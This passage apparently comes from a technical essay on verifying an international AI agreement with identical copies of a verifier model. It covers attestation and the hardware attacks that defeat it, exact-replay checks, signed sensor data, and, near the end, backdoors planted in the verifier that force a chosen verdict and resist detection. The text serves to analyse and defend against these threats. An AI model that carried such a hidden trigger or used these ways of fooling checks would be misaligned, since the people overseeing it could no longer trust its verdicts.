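The states will sometimes want a new version of the verifier because they have found a fault or data centres have changed. They might also replace it often as a defence in itself. Each new version needs a new manifest with both signatures, a version number, a starting date and the hash of the previous manifest. Including that hash links the manifests into a chain, so neither state can quietly remove or rewrite an old one.

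Each time a state prepares a replacement, it gets another chance to produce two files with the same hash, so B should pick a new random number for every replacement.

An old signature does not expire by itself. If version 3 has a known weakness, A could keep running it after the states adopt version 4, and its manifest would still pass every check. Windows had a similar problem with old MD5 signatures. Each verdict should therefore include the root hash of the manifest for the model that produced it, and both states need a current list of valid versions. Harack and colleagues describe a suitable model registry, a database that records each model's fingerprint, its maker, and the tests it has been through. A and B could each keep a copy and sign every entry.

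Withdrawal is harder, because the states have to decide who can order it. If both must consent, A can block the withdrawal of a version that it has learned to fool. If either can act alone, A can withdraw the verifier just before an unwelcome verdict, which restores the veto that identical copies were supposed to remove. Commercial practice helps little here, because a company that recalls its own model doesn't have this problem.

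One compromise is to let either state withdraw a version, but only for future cases. Cases in which A has already committed to its evidence would go ahead. A reserve version that both states had signed in advance would take over the next day. A could withdraw the reserve too, so the treaty would have to limit how often each state may do this. Both should also keep the withdrawn files, because they may need to rerun an old case if someone disputes the verdict, and storing 800 gigabytes per version costs very little.

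## How attestation shows which model is running

State A could keep the agreed file on its disk, where it would pass every hash check by B's inspectors, and use a different model for the verdicts. This matters most when the evidence is secret, because B can't check the verdict by running its own copy on A's logs.

Attestation gives B the chip's own list of what it has loaded. The chip signs this list inside a trusted execution environment, using a key that even the machine's owner should not be able to read.

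### From the chip's key to a signed verdict

Suppose B wants a verdict on A's logs for March. The exchange could have six steps. The first five are standard attestation, and the sixth is an addition from Duddu and He's prototype.

1. The chip's maker gives it a key. The key is secret and unique to the chip, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. A can't pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one, because an ordinary computer has no certified key.
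2. The chip measures what it loads. It hashes its start-up software and every file in the manifest, so a doctored tokenizer would show up in the report. The chip has to hash the copy in its protected memory, because A could swap a file on the disk between the check and the run.
3. B sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. This prevents A from sending a report it saved last year, when it was still running the agreed model.
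4. The chip signs a report. In the simplest case this is σ = Sign(Hash(code), r), where r is B's random number and only the chip has the key that makes the signature. If A edits the report, the signature no longer fits.
5. B compares the report with the manifest. It checks the certificate, the signature, the random number and every hash. This catches a genuine chip that is running the wrong model. Such a chip produces a valid signature, but the hash of the weights differs from the one in the manifest.
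6. The chip ties the verdict to the run. B now knows what the chip loaded, but A could still attach February's "consistent" to March's report. So the chip also signs σ′ = Sign(Hash(p, i, m, y), r), where p is the instructions, i the signed hash of the logs, m the signed hash of the weights, and y the verdict. A can't change any of the four without breaking the signature.

B should send its challenge only after A has published the hash of the March logs. Otherwise A could run several edited versions of the logs on the attested machine and submit whichever one got the verdict "consistent". Attestation can't stop A from testing those versions on a private copy of the model before publishing the hash.

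If a defector later brings out a copy of the March logs, B can use the hash to check whether the verifier read that version or a cleaned-up one.

A also needs some protection in this exchange, since the time a verdict takes could reveal something about the logs. Duddu and He address this by making the model produce the same number of tokens every time and discarding the padding.

### What attestation costs

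Duddu and He measured how much time attestation adds on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Hashing the inputs and outputs and getting a hardware signature increased the running time by 0.02% to 0.18%, depending on the task. Running a model inside a trusted execution environment adds more time, but less than 7% in the benchmarks they cite. For a verdict that takes an hour, the environment would therefore add about four minutes at most, and the attestation no more than seven seconds.

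In a further test, the environment created its own signing key and the hardware attested to that key once, which cut the overhead to 0.014% or less. With only a few verdicts a month, A and B don't need this saving and can request a hardware signature for each one.

Hashing the weights is slower. The prototype took about a minute to hash models with seven to nine billion weights, so at the same speed the verifier's 400 billion could take nearly an hour. Duddu and He hash the weights once, when the machine starts, and reuse the result. B may prefer a fresh hash for every case, so that A has less time to alter the weights in memory after the check.

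The prototype's size is a more serious limit, because its models had to fit on a single graphics chip with 94 gigabytes of memory. The verifier's 800 gigabytes would need at least nine such chips. Duddu and He expect larger models to be straightforward, since several chips can work together, but they did not test this. B would need a report from each chip and would also have to know that all the chips were in the same machine.

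### Trusting the chip's maker

When B checks a certificate, it relies on the company that issued it, such as Intel or Nvidia. If the inspected state were the United States, its government could order that company to certify a key stored on an ordinary computer. All of B's checks would still pass, because whoever held the key could sign a message containing the right random number and hashes copied from the manifest.

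If the checking state is the one with the chip industry, the inspected state should worry about the chip leaking its secrets more than about false verdicts. It has the logs and its own copy of the model, so it can check a verdict by repeating the run on hardware it trusts.

State A could keep the machine off every network and inside a shielded room, so that only the verdict and the signed report come out. But the signature can still hide information. Some common signature methods use a random number that the chip picks, and a rigged chip could replace that number with 256 bits of A's encrypted logs, which is more information than a hundred three-way verdicts could carry. The states can avoid this by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature for each report.

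B wants a chip that A's companies could not have rigged, while A wants to rule out bugging by B's companies. Few advanced chips satisfy both conditions.

### The attacks of 2025

Even if the chip's maker is honest, the chip must resist physical tampering, because A owns the machine and can take it apart whenever it likes. Researchers have been breaking trusted execution environments for years. *SGX.fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues) describes numerous hardware attacks on Intel's version, SGX, and repeated patches from Intel. BadRAM, an attack disclosed in late 2024, broke the attestation of AMD's version with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. AMD then added a check against it (De Meulemeester and Wilke, *BadRAM*, 2025).

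Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 were harder to patch. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Protection broken | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Full access to read and change SGX's protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
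| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine and other signing keys from an AMD machine |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for a treaty. The researchers took the signing key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection, by presenting another computer's report as their own. They did this by subverting the Intel side of the system, without breaking into the Nvidia chip.

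A could do the same to its verifier. Once A had extracted a single key, it could run any model on any computer and send B reports in which every hash matched the manifest.

The practical obstacles would hardly slow A down. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account of TEE.fail in which the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's core. That requirement might stop an outsider, but A already runs the operating system and owns the building. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, which a government could also have easily afforded.

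The Hacker News (2025) quotes a comparison in which WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. These are separate harms for a cloud customer, but the distinction matters less in the treaty because A is already entitled to read the logs and the weights. The only secret on the machine that A must not read is the signing key, because with it A could forge everything else.

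B might not find the interposer during an inspection. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, someone with access to the motherboard can carry out that attack without leaving a trace. The university gives data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as examples of those with such access.

### How the makers replied

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption had never covered attackers with physical access, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to list the attacks in the usual public register of vulnerabilities. It pointed to an optional setting on its newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised anyone who relies on attestation to check how well the machine is physically protected. Intel kept the same position after the later attack,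 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason.

This answer is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, who can usually rely on the company to keep strangers away from its servers. It doesn't help B, because the attacker B worries about controls the building.

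The situation had improved only a little by 2026. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The company chose weaker encryption for its server chips so that they could protect up to a terabyte. An 800-gigabyte verifier would not have fit in the memory the older chips could protect.

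De Meulemeester and Wilke mention two lasting solutions. One is strong cryptography for memory, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The other is building the memory into the same package as the processor, which is inflexible and limits the amount of memory.

Meanwhile, some users now require more than a valid certificate. They check that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or they accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. Checking the location doesn't help B if the machine is in A's own data centre. A list of approved processors is more useful, but only if B has had somebody watching those processors since it approved them.

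### What the surveys conclude about today's chips

Scher and Thiergart, who study AI treaties, also warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine six ways to verify an agreement, one of which uses security features built into AI chips. They think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that the features face severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust. They expect states to be able to get round both the chip features and separate monitoring devices until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The working paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

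Harack and colleagues rate whole types of agreement instead of individual chips. They judge that nobody today could verify rules about what data centres compute, but that states could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

These judgements are about monitoring huge sites. Baker and colleagues, for instance, consider thousands of chips running for months. The verifier might need only a rack or two, which two governments can guard much more closely than a whole industry. This makes physical protection more promising for A's copy than the surveys' conclusions might suggest.

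### Guards and seals

The simplest remedy is to put A's official copy in a room that A's staff can't enter without B's staff. Scher and Thiergart note more generally that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

States have accepted on-site monitors before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union monitored three missile assembly plants on each other's territory. Thirty monitors lived and worked near each plant and checked what came out. A single computer room would probably need fewer people, but they would have to be there day and night.

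A guarded room brings back a little of the blocking problem that identical copies were supposed to solve, because State A could expel the guards just before an unwelcome verdict. State B would know at once, however, and could still run its own copy on the shared evidence.

Seals are cheaper. The International Atomic Energy Agency seals containers of nuclear material so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened them, and it gives the seals identifying features that are hard to counterfeit. It also uses cameras so that inspectors can visit less often. B could seal the verifier's case and the door of the room in the same way.

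However, a seal can only show B that somebody has already opened the machine. If B last checked the seal in March and finds it broken in June, B has to distrust every verdict since March. It must also stop accepting that chip's key, because A may have copied it.

A better enclosure would destroy the key as soon as anyone opened it. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in an enclosure. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But a false alarm would also destroy the chip, and A could set off the alarm on purpose when it expected to lose a case. The treaty would therefore need to provide a spare machine and a rule for cases that the alarm interrupts.

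The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism about combining such methods. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, while some weaker predecessors missed serious violations. The strongest systems used inspectors, seals, cameras, satellites and intelligence together, and none relied on a single device remaining trustworthy while the inspected state held it.

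### Choosing a machine at random

Guards and seals protect the machine once it is in the room, but A could have tampered with it before it arrived. If B took the machine apart to check, B couldn't trust that it still worked properly afterward, so B can take apart another one just like it instead.

Suppose A supplies two machines that are meant to be identical. The states draw lots to decide which one to install in the guarded room, and B takes the other to its own laboratory and opens it. B has an even chance of getting a rigged machine if A has rigged one of them, and is certain to get one if A has rigged both.

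If B opens all but one of n machines, a single rigged machine has a 1/n chance of escaping inspection. The states can also repeat the draw by replacing the machine every quarter with one from a new pair. If A rigs one machine in each pair, it has a (1/2)⁴ chance, or about 6%, of getting through the year undetected. But it has a 50% chance of getting through the first quarter, and it may want only one important false verdict.

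This uses up one opened machine for every pair. If each machine costs $400,000, four pairs a year would cost $1.6 million, which is cheap by the standards of arms control.

So that neither state controls the draw, A and B could each commit to a secret choice of 0 or 1 by hashing it together with a long random number, as they do for short items in the manifest. They then reveal their choices and install machine one if the sum is odd or machine two if it is even. The result is fair as long as at least one of them chose at random. A state that refuses to reveal its choice after seeing the other's would have to forfeit the draw.

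If B supplies the machines instead, A can use the same method and open one to look for hidden transmitters. If a neutral country supplies three machines, each state can open one and they can install the third.

All of this assumes that B can recognise a rigged machine when it opens one. An extra circuit board is easy to spot, but a few altered transistors among billions are not. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem. Random selection can't expose a flaw that the factory built into every chip unless B knows what a clean chip looks like.

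According to Baker, arms-control inspectors have used random choice to decide where and when to inspect and which items to examine, so that a state can't cheat with items it knows nobody will check. His review does not seem to include a treaty in which the parties picked one of two identical devices at random and opened the other, but it does include related safeguards for equipment. Under START I, a treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the inspected state could supply some of the inspectors' equipment and check the rest, and the inspectors could test their instruments against known standards to make sure nobody had sabotaged them.

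### Using chips from both states

A could also run each case on two machines, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips, and B could accept a verdict only if both machines signed it. A government that could order its own chipmaker to forge a certificate would also need the other side's chipmaker to forge one.

This is good protection against a dishonest maker but much weaker protection against a dishonest owner. A holds both machines, and if it can extract a key from one, it may well be able to extract a key from the other. The second machine also adds another way for A's secrets to leak. Chips of different designs can round numbers slightly differently, so their results might sometimes differ even when neither machine has been tampered with.

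A and B might do better with a small chip that only hashes files and signs reports. Baker and colleagues call for openly published, thoroughly vetted designs for such security features, and Harack and colleagues favour narrow-purpose hardware. Both states could study every part of a simple design and have it made with older, larger circuits that are easier to inspect under a microscope. They would still need a way to confirm that the chip was measuring the model that produced the verdict and not an untampered copy running beside it.

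Somebody would also have to manufacture the chip. If a factory in A's territory made a thousand of them, B could pick 300 at random, open them, and compare them with the design. If A had rigged ten of the thousand, the chance that B's sample included none of them would be less than 3%. The states could then take the chips they use from the remaining 700.

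## Running both copies and comparing their answers

When the evidence is shared, B can run its own copy of the verifier on it, using hardware B trusts, and see whether the answer matches A's. This check, which joint custody wouldn't allow, means B doesn't have to rely on A's chips.

### Committing to a verdict

Suppose the case concerns a data centre in A, and the shared evidence is forty satellite images and a month of readings from the electricity grid. The states could handle the case in five steps.

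1. They fix the evidence. Both sign a list of the files, in order, with a hash for each. If B has a sharper version of one image, the hashes will differ and the states will find out before anyone runs the model.
2. Each state runs its own copy on its own chips, with the settings in the manifest.
3. Each commits to its verdict. It publishes a hash of the verdict together with the case number, its own name and a long random number. The random number stops the other state from guessing the verdict.
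4. Both reveal. Each publishes its verdict and random number, and the other recomputes the hash.
5. They compare the verdicts.

Step 3 includes the state's name because otherwise A could copy B's hash, wait for B to reveal its verdict and random number, and then repeat them as its own.

If the states simply announced their verdicts, whichever went second could adjust its answer. State A might hear "inconsistent" from State B and reply "more evidence needed" to gain time. If both states must commit to their verdicts before either reveals one, A can still lie, but it has to choose its lie before it knows B's answer. If a state sees the other's verdict and then refuses to reveal its own, the treaty could treat the refusal as acceptance of the verdict it saw.

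Suppose both copies produce "inconsistent" but A commits to "consistent". When the states reveal their verdicts, B knows that A has either lied or made a mistake, because B ran the agreed model on the agreed files. B doesn't have to trust any chip but its own to know this. A has the same protection if B invents a violation. But a third country would see only two conflicting claims, so the states also need a way to show others which of them is wrong.

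Matching verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. An input that causes a wrong verdict in one copy will cause the same one in the other, and with only three possible verdicts, A could guess the right one without running the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests a way to prevent guessing. A hash of one set of internal values, taken from the model's last layer at the end of a long text, can act as a fingerprint of every calculation that led to it. If A and B include this hash in their commitments, A can't match B's by luck. But even when both states run the model honestly, their hashes match only if the calculations agree to the last bit, and often they don't.

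### Why honest copies can disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the other 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example, in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

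A language model adds up billions of products for every token, and the chip divides the long sums among its processing units. How it divides them depends on the chip's design, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. On a commercial service, differences between runs come from changes in the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are using the service. Thinking Machines showed that random timing, with units finishing in a different order each time, is rarely the cause, although many engineers had blamed it. A chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

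The differences start out tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured changes of about 0.0000001 in numerical summaries of text when only the batch size changed, and about twice that between two common types of processor. But when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks. The model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

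In 2025, Thinking Machines ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025). If A's and B's copies gave different answers to a borderline case in the same way, each state could honestly accuse the other of cheating.

### Making the answers match exactly

Thinking Machines rewrote the small programs that do the model's arithmetic so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, reports that all 1,000 answers were identical with these programs. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20%, although that figure may describe one operation and not the whole model. At that rate, a one-hour verdict would take 75 minutes, which the states could easily accept. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has since claimed minimal slowdown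 from similar programs in its V4 model.

A and B can control batch size even more easily, because their verifier has no other users. They can run each case alone and specify a batch size of one in the manifest.

Different chips are a harder problem. Thinking Machines' fix gives identical answers only on the same hardware and software, and A may want to use Chinese chips while B uses American ones. Cankaya tested what has to stay the same. On rented Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit whenever five things were fixed:

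- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- the way several chips divided the work
- the software versions
- the batch size

Two chips of the same type from different rental companies also produced matching outputs, except when running a few AI models with compressed weights. The software for those models added some results in whatever order they arrived.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates Nvidia's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. With a program like this, A could check a verdict from B's Nvidia chips without owning or trusting an Nvidia chip.

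The imitation would be slow, but perhaps fast enough. A case with 100,000 tokens of evidence takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ operations on a model with 400 billion weights. A large server processor can do at most about 27 trillion operations a second, so it would need at least fifty minutes. The imitation would be much slower than that, since Cankaya hasn't optimised it, but A could use many processors and take a week. A bigger problem is that Cankaya tested the program on a model with 4 billion weights, a hundredth of the verifier's size. The program also doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use, in which only part of the model works on each token.

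The states could avoid much of this by choosing a verifier that adds in whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. They would also have to set the scale that converts the model's values to whole numbers in advance. *Signed but Steerable* measured changes of up to 0.03 with a common 8-bit format, because the software set the scale based on everything in the batch.

### Accepting small differences

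If exact agreement is impractical, the states could accept answers that are close enough. Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to do this for companies that buy access to a model and want to check whether the seller is running it properly.

Under the treaty, A would send B the verifier's full written reasoning along with the seed. B runs this text through its own copy in a single pass and works out which token its copy would have picked at each point with the same seed. The gap at each point is the difference between the score B's copy gives its own choice and the score it gives A's token. If the tokens match, the gap is zero. If the scores are 14.2 and 14.1, the gap is 0.1. B rejects A's run if the average gap is above a limit that the states set in advance using runs they knew to be honest.

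In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched. The method detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A variant that compares compressed internal values needed only two tokens, but it can't replace the check on A's choice of tokens, because A could write its own reasoning in favour of "consistent", run that text through the real model, and hand over internal values that match perfectly.

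The method worked less well when Karvonen and colleagues allowed for honest runs on different kinds of chip. For one model, the limit had to be so loose that the standard test missed two small changes: a slight increase in randomness, and a planted bug that picked at random between the model's top two choices for 1% of tokens. When both sides used matching hardware, the test caught both changes within a few thousand tokens.

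One widely used software package also differed from the others about as much as a deliberate cut in precision did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main results, but they say users must decide for themselves whether such differences are acceptable. Two rival states would have to negotiate that decision, and A would have a reason to argue for a looser limit.

A customer can use averages to check whether a service is generally sound, but A may need only one false verdict. Suppose the verifier produces a score between 0 and 1, a score of 0.5 or more means "inconsistent", and the states accept differences of up to 0.02 between their copies. If B's copy gives 0.505 and A reports 0.497, which means "consistent", B has to accept that the 0.008 difference could be honest.

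State A might not have to invent a score to get the answer "consistent". If honest chips and settings spread the score evenly between 0.495 and 0.515, a quarter of them will give that answer. By trying ten different settings, A has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding at least one that does, and it can then report a genuine hardware result. The manifest should therefore name one setup for each state rather than a list of acceptable ones.

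A guard band, here from 0.48 to 0.52, would limit the damage further, because any score within it would count as "more evidence needed". If B's copy gives 0.53, A can claim a score as low as 0.51, but this only delays the case without clearing A. *Signed but Steerable* uses a similar band when it compares rounded values, and the checker's own recomputation determines which cases are ambiguous. The drawback for the treaty is that more cases would end without a firm verdict.

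### Narrowing a dispute to one calculation

If the two states have agreed on an exact order of arithmetic and their verdicts still disagree, they can search for the first step where their calculations differ. Computer scientists already use this kind of search to settle disputes over long computations, although no published design seems to apply it to a treaty verifier. A neutral referee could rerun the whole case instead, but would need the whole verifier, which neither state may want to hand over.

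If the verifier has 120 layers, each layer takes ten operations, and the model writes 1,000 tokens before its verdict, the calculation has 1.2 million steps. The states agree at the start, because they signed the same evidence, and disagree at the end. The referee asks each state for a hash of everything in its model's memory after step 600,000. If the hashes match, the calculations diverged after that step, and if they differ, the calculations had already diverged by then. Each question like this halves the range of steps left to search, so 21 questions are enough to find a step that both states began with the same numbers and finished with different ones.

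That step might be a matrix multiplication that produces 16,384 numbers, each of them a sum of 16,384 products. With another 14 questions, the referee finds one number on which the states differ, and with 14 more, the first place where their running totals for that number differ. After 49 questions, the referee has only one multiplication and one addition left to check, which a person could do on paper using the rounding rules in the manifest.

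The referee also needs the weight used in that multiplication. Either state can supply the 64 MiB block that contains it, along with the 14 neighbouring hashes that tie the block to the manifest. The referee therefore sees only one of the 11,921 blocks.

A can't avoid being caught by lying about the intermediate hashes. If its final verdict is false, the calculation it claims to have done must contain a false step, and lying only changes where the search finds one. The treaty would need to set a deadline for each answer so that A couldn't just stop replying.

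The search depends on exact arithmetic. If honest copies round differently, it will stop at the first harmless difference and never reach the lie. Allowing a small error at each step doesn't solve this, because A could push many of the 1.2 million steps slightly in its own favour and let the errors add up.

### Rerunning a case on secret evidence

B can't take A's detailed logs home and run its own copy on them, but it might be able to run its copy inside A's building. The nearest published design is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant for the broader task of checking what a whole data centre's AI chips are doing.

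The system starts with taps on the fibre-optic cables that connect A's AI servers to the outside. A simple glass splitter copies the light, and a device hashes the data as it passes. The device sends B only the hashes, so the data stays with A. A gets a copy of everything the device sends, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

Later, B picks some of the hashes at random and asks to check them. A has to bring the matching data into a closed room whose only outside connections are a few controlled cables. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, each with parts from different suppliers. Each group receives the same data, checks it against the hashes, repeats the original calculation and looks for violations. The groups release a result only if they agree.

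B could try to use its computer to smuggle secrets out with the result, for example by varying the timing or brightness of the light. A therefore passes the signal through its own equipment, which reads it and sends a fresh copy. B gets that copy back inside the room and can check that A hasn't altered the message. Exact arithmetic matters here too, because if computers working correctly could give slightly different outputs, B could hide secrets in the differences.

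To apply this method to the treaty, A and B would each install their own copy of the verifier in the room and run both on A's logs. B would then have a verdict from its own hardware, so it wouldn't need to rely on an attestation from A's. But B's machine would have read A's secrets, so B could never take it back unless the states were sure they had wiped it.

The two states have to trust different things:

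- B has to trust its own computers in the room, and it has to be confident that the taps cover every cable.
- A has to trust its own computers, and it has to be confident that B's machine can't send anything out of the room by radio, sound or the power line.
- Both have to trust the glass splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope, and the guards and sensors around the site.

B may not fully trust even its own fast AI chips, which are too complicated to check. Cankaya suggests pairing them with a small, simple device that B can trust. The device gives the chips the input but not A's claimed answer, so a rigged chip can't just copy that answer. The device then compares the two answers itself.

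B's machine could also leak one bit at a time by failing on purpose, since A would have to tell B that something had gone wrong. The states would need to agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if it was exceeded.

Cankaya's alternative to the closed room is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that would let A prove what the model answered without showing anyone the logs. It suits identical copies well because current methods require both sides to know the model's architecture, which B already does. A published system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did in the tests Cankaya cites, proving one pass through the verifier AI would take about 75 minutes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a much longer estimate for the smaller model, 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer,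 but it assumes a separate proof for every token.

These proofs work on whole numbers, and Cankaya describes reproducing an AI chip's rounding in such a proof as an open problem. A verifier that uses whole-number arithmetic might avoid this problem.

### Objections about cost and false alarms

Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Some readers of the online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, doubted that exact replay could cost so little. One argued that every part of the software, from the maths libraries to the data pipeline, would have to behave identically every time, and that any update could break this. Such failures would hurt honest users as well as cheats, and give everyone a reason to move their work to unmonitored machines.

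Cankaya replied that the common software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that developers want repeatability because it makes training more stable. The reader conceded the point for running models but not for training them.

That concession covers most of what A and B need. They only have to replay the verifier, and each can keep one machine with frozen software for that. The objection would apply again if they also wanted to replay the training runs in A's data centres.

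The same reader warned that if the AI inspectors in the closed room often flag innocent work, B will learn to ignore them, and A can hide a real violation among the false alarms. Cankaya acknowledges part of this in the draft. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, and the states would need an agreed procedure for telling these causes apart. The draft leaves much of that procedure to negotiators.

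Running the case again will usually rule out an error caused by a cosmic ray, which is unlikely to flip the same bit twice. It won't catch a mistaken verdict, because identical copies will repeat the mistake exactly. If the verdict wrongly accuses A of cheating, A would have to persuade B that the verifier was wrong, which A would also claim if it had cheated.

### Signing the evidence at its source

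Agreement between the two copies doesn't show that the files they received were accurate. If state A doctors a power reading before both copies process it, both may give the same wrong verdict.

Arms-control researchers faced this problem long before AI verifiers existed. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied the cryptography of verifying a nuclear test ban (WordDisk, *Gustavus Simmons*). In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) asks how two parties who expect each other to cheat can both trust the system that collects the data.

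Suppose B places a seismic station in A's territory to detect underground explosions. The readings travel to B over A's cables, so B worries that A will change them. If the station encrypted its messages, A couldn't usefully alter them, but A couldn't read them either and might suspect the station of spying. The station therefore has to send data that A can read but can't forge.

The station could send each reading in plain text, followed by a short code computed from the reading and a secret key that B also holds. A can read the message but can't produce a valid code for a false one. B can, however, because anyone with the key to check a code can also make one. If B accused A of a nuclear test, A could say that B had invented the reading, and other countries couldn't tell whether it had.

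A digital signature removes this difficulty by separating the ability to check a message from the ability to sign one. The station signs with a private key that stays sealed inside it, and everyone else gets the public key. A can read each message and confirm that it contains nothing extra, B can confirm that A hasn't altered it, and a third country can check the signature for itself. As long as the private key stays in the station, neither A nor B can forge a reading.

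Simmons also lists retransmission as a possible trick. A could record the data from a quiet day and send it again on the day of a test, and the signature would still be valid. A time and serial number in each signed message would expose this.

Test-ban researchers later worked on using such signatures in practice. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members, and signatures at every critical station. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes how a Sandia team in 1999 signed data at a station that detects radioactive particles and verified it at a data centre. The team also signed the commands sent to the station and replaced its keys remotely. Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, pointed out that such a network also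 needs a trusted way to create and distribute keys, since B would gain nothing from a signature if A had supplied the public key and kept the private one.

Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) applied a similar idea to monitoring warheads. Their device confirms that data comes from genuine monitoring equipment, signs it, and sends it to the host country, which reviews it and forwards it to the monitoring country. The host can check for secrets before the data leaves the country, but it can't change a reading without invalidating the signature.

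A and B could use sealed power meters in the same way. Each meter would sign its readings, and both copies of the verifier would process them as shared evidence. Satellite images need signatures too, because A has as much reason to suspect B's photographs as B has to suspect A's meters. A signature shows only that the data hasn't changed since the instrument recorded it. A could still bypass the meter with a second power line, so B's inspectors would have to check the wiring.

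A's own logs are harder to authenticate because A's computers write them, so A's signature would show only that A vouches for them. Cankaya's taps would help because they hash the traffic as it passes, so A can't replace it later with a cleaner version. But the taps cover only the buildings where B has installed them. When a reader objected that a state could build secret data centres, Cankaya agreed and said the solutions were more political than technical.

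## Faults planted in the model before it was copied

If State A's laboratories built the verifier and planted a backdoor in it before the states hashed the model, the manifest certifies the backdoored model and attestation confirms that A is running it.

Suppose state A trained the verifier to answer "consistent" whenever five particular words appear in order in an engineer's note. Two years later, A hides an illegal training run and adds a note with those words to its logs, and the verifier answers "consistent". If state B could run its own copy on the logs, it would get the same answer, because its copy has the same fault.

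B has the same weights as A but doesn't know the trigger, which the weights don't contain as readable text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, and trying them all at a million a second would take ten billion years. A could also use a backdoor against B. For instance, it could hide a different trigger in the satellite photographs it supplies of B's data centres, so that both copies answer "inconsistent".

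### What "undetectable" means

B's engineers might be unable to find a backdoor, however hard they look. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that detecting a backdoor is infeasible for some models, given standard cryptographic assumptions. They consider models with two possible answers, +1 and −1. A dishonest trainer produces a model h and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input x slightly, to x′, so that h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can tell h from an honestly trained model.

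Their method for hiding a fault from query-only testing works on any such model. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and overrides the normal answer if it finds one. Under the treaty, A could sign one part of its logs and hide the signature in the last digits of the temperature readings. A 512-bit signature would need 512 readings, with an odd digit for 1 and an even digit for 0. B could test the model for years without finding a log that triggers the fault, because finding one would amount to forging A's signature.

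With access to the weights, B might notice the signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. B could then reject the model. But B still couldn't construct an input that triggers the backdoor, even after seeing inputs that A had used to do so.

The construction that resists white-box inspection covers a much narrower class of models. These are networks with a single hidden layer, whose trainer draws that layer's numbers at random and never adjusts them. In the main example, known as random Fourier features, the model's answer is the sign of

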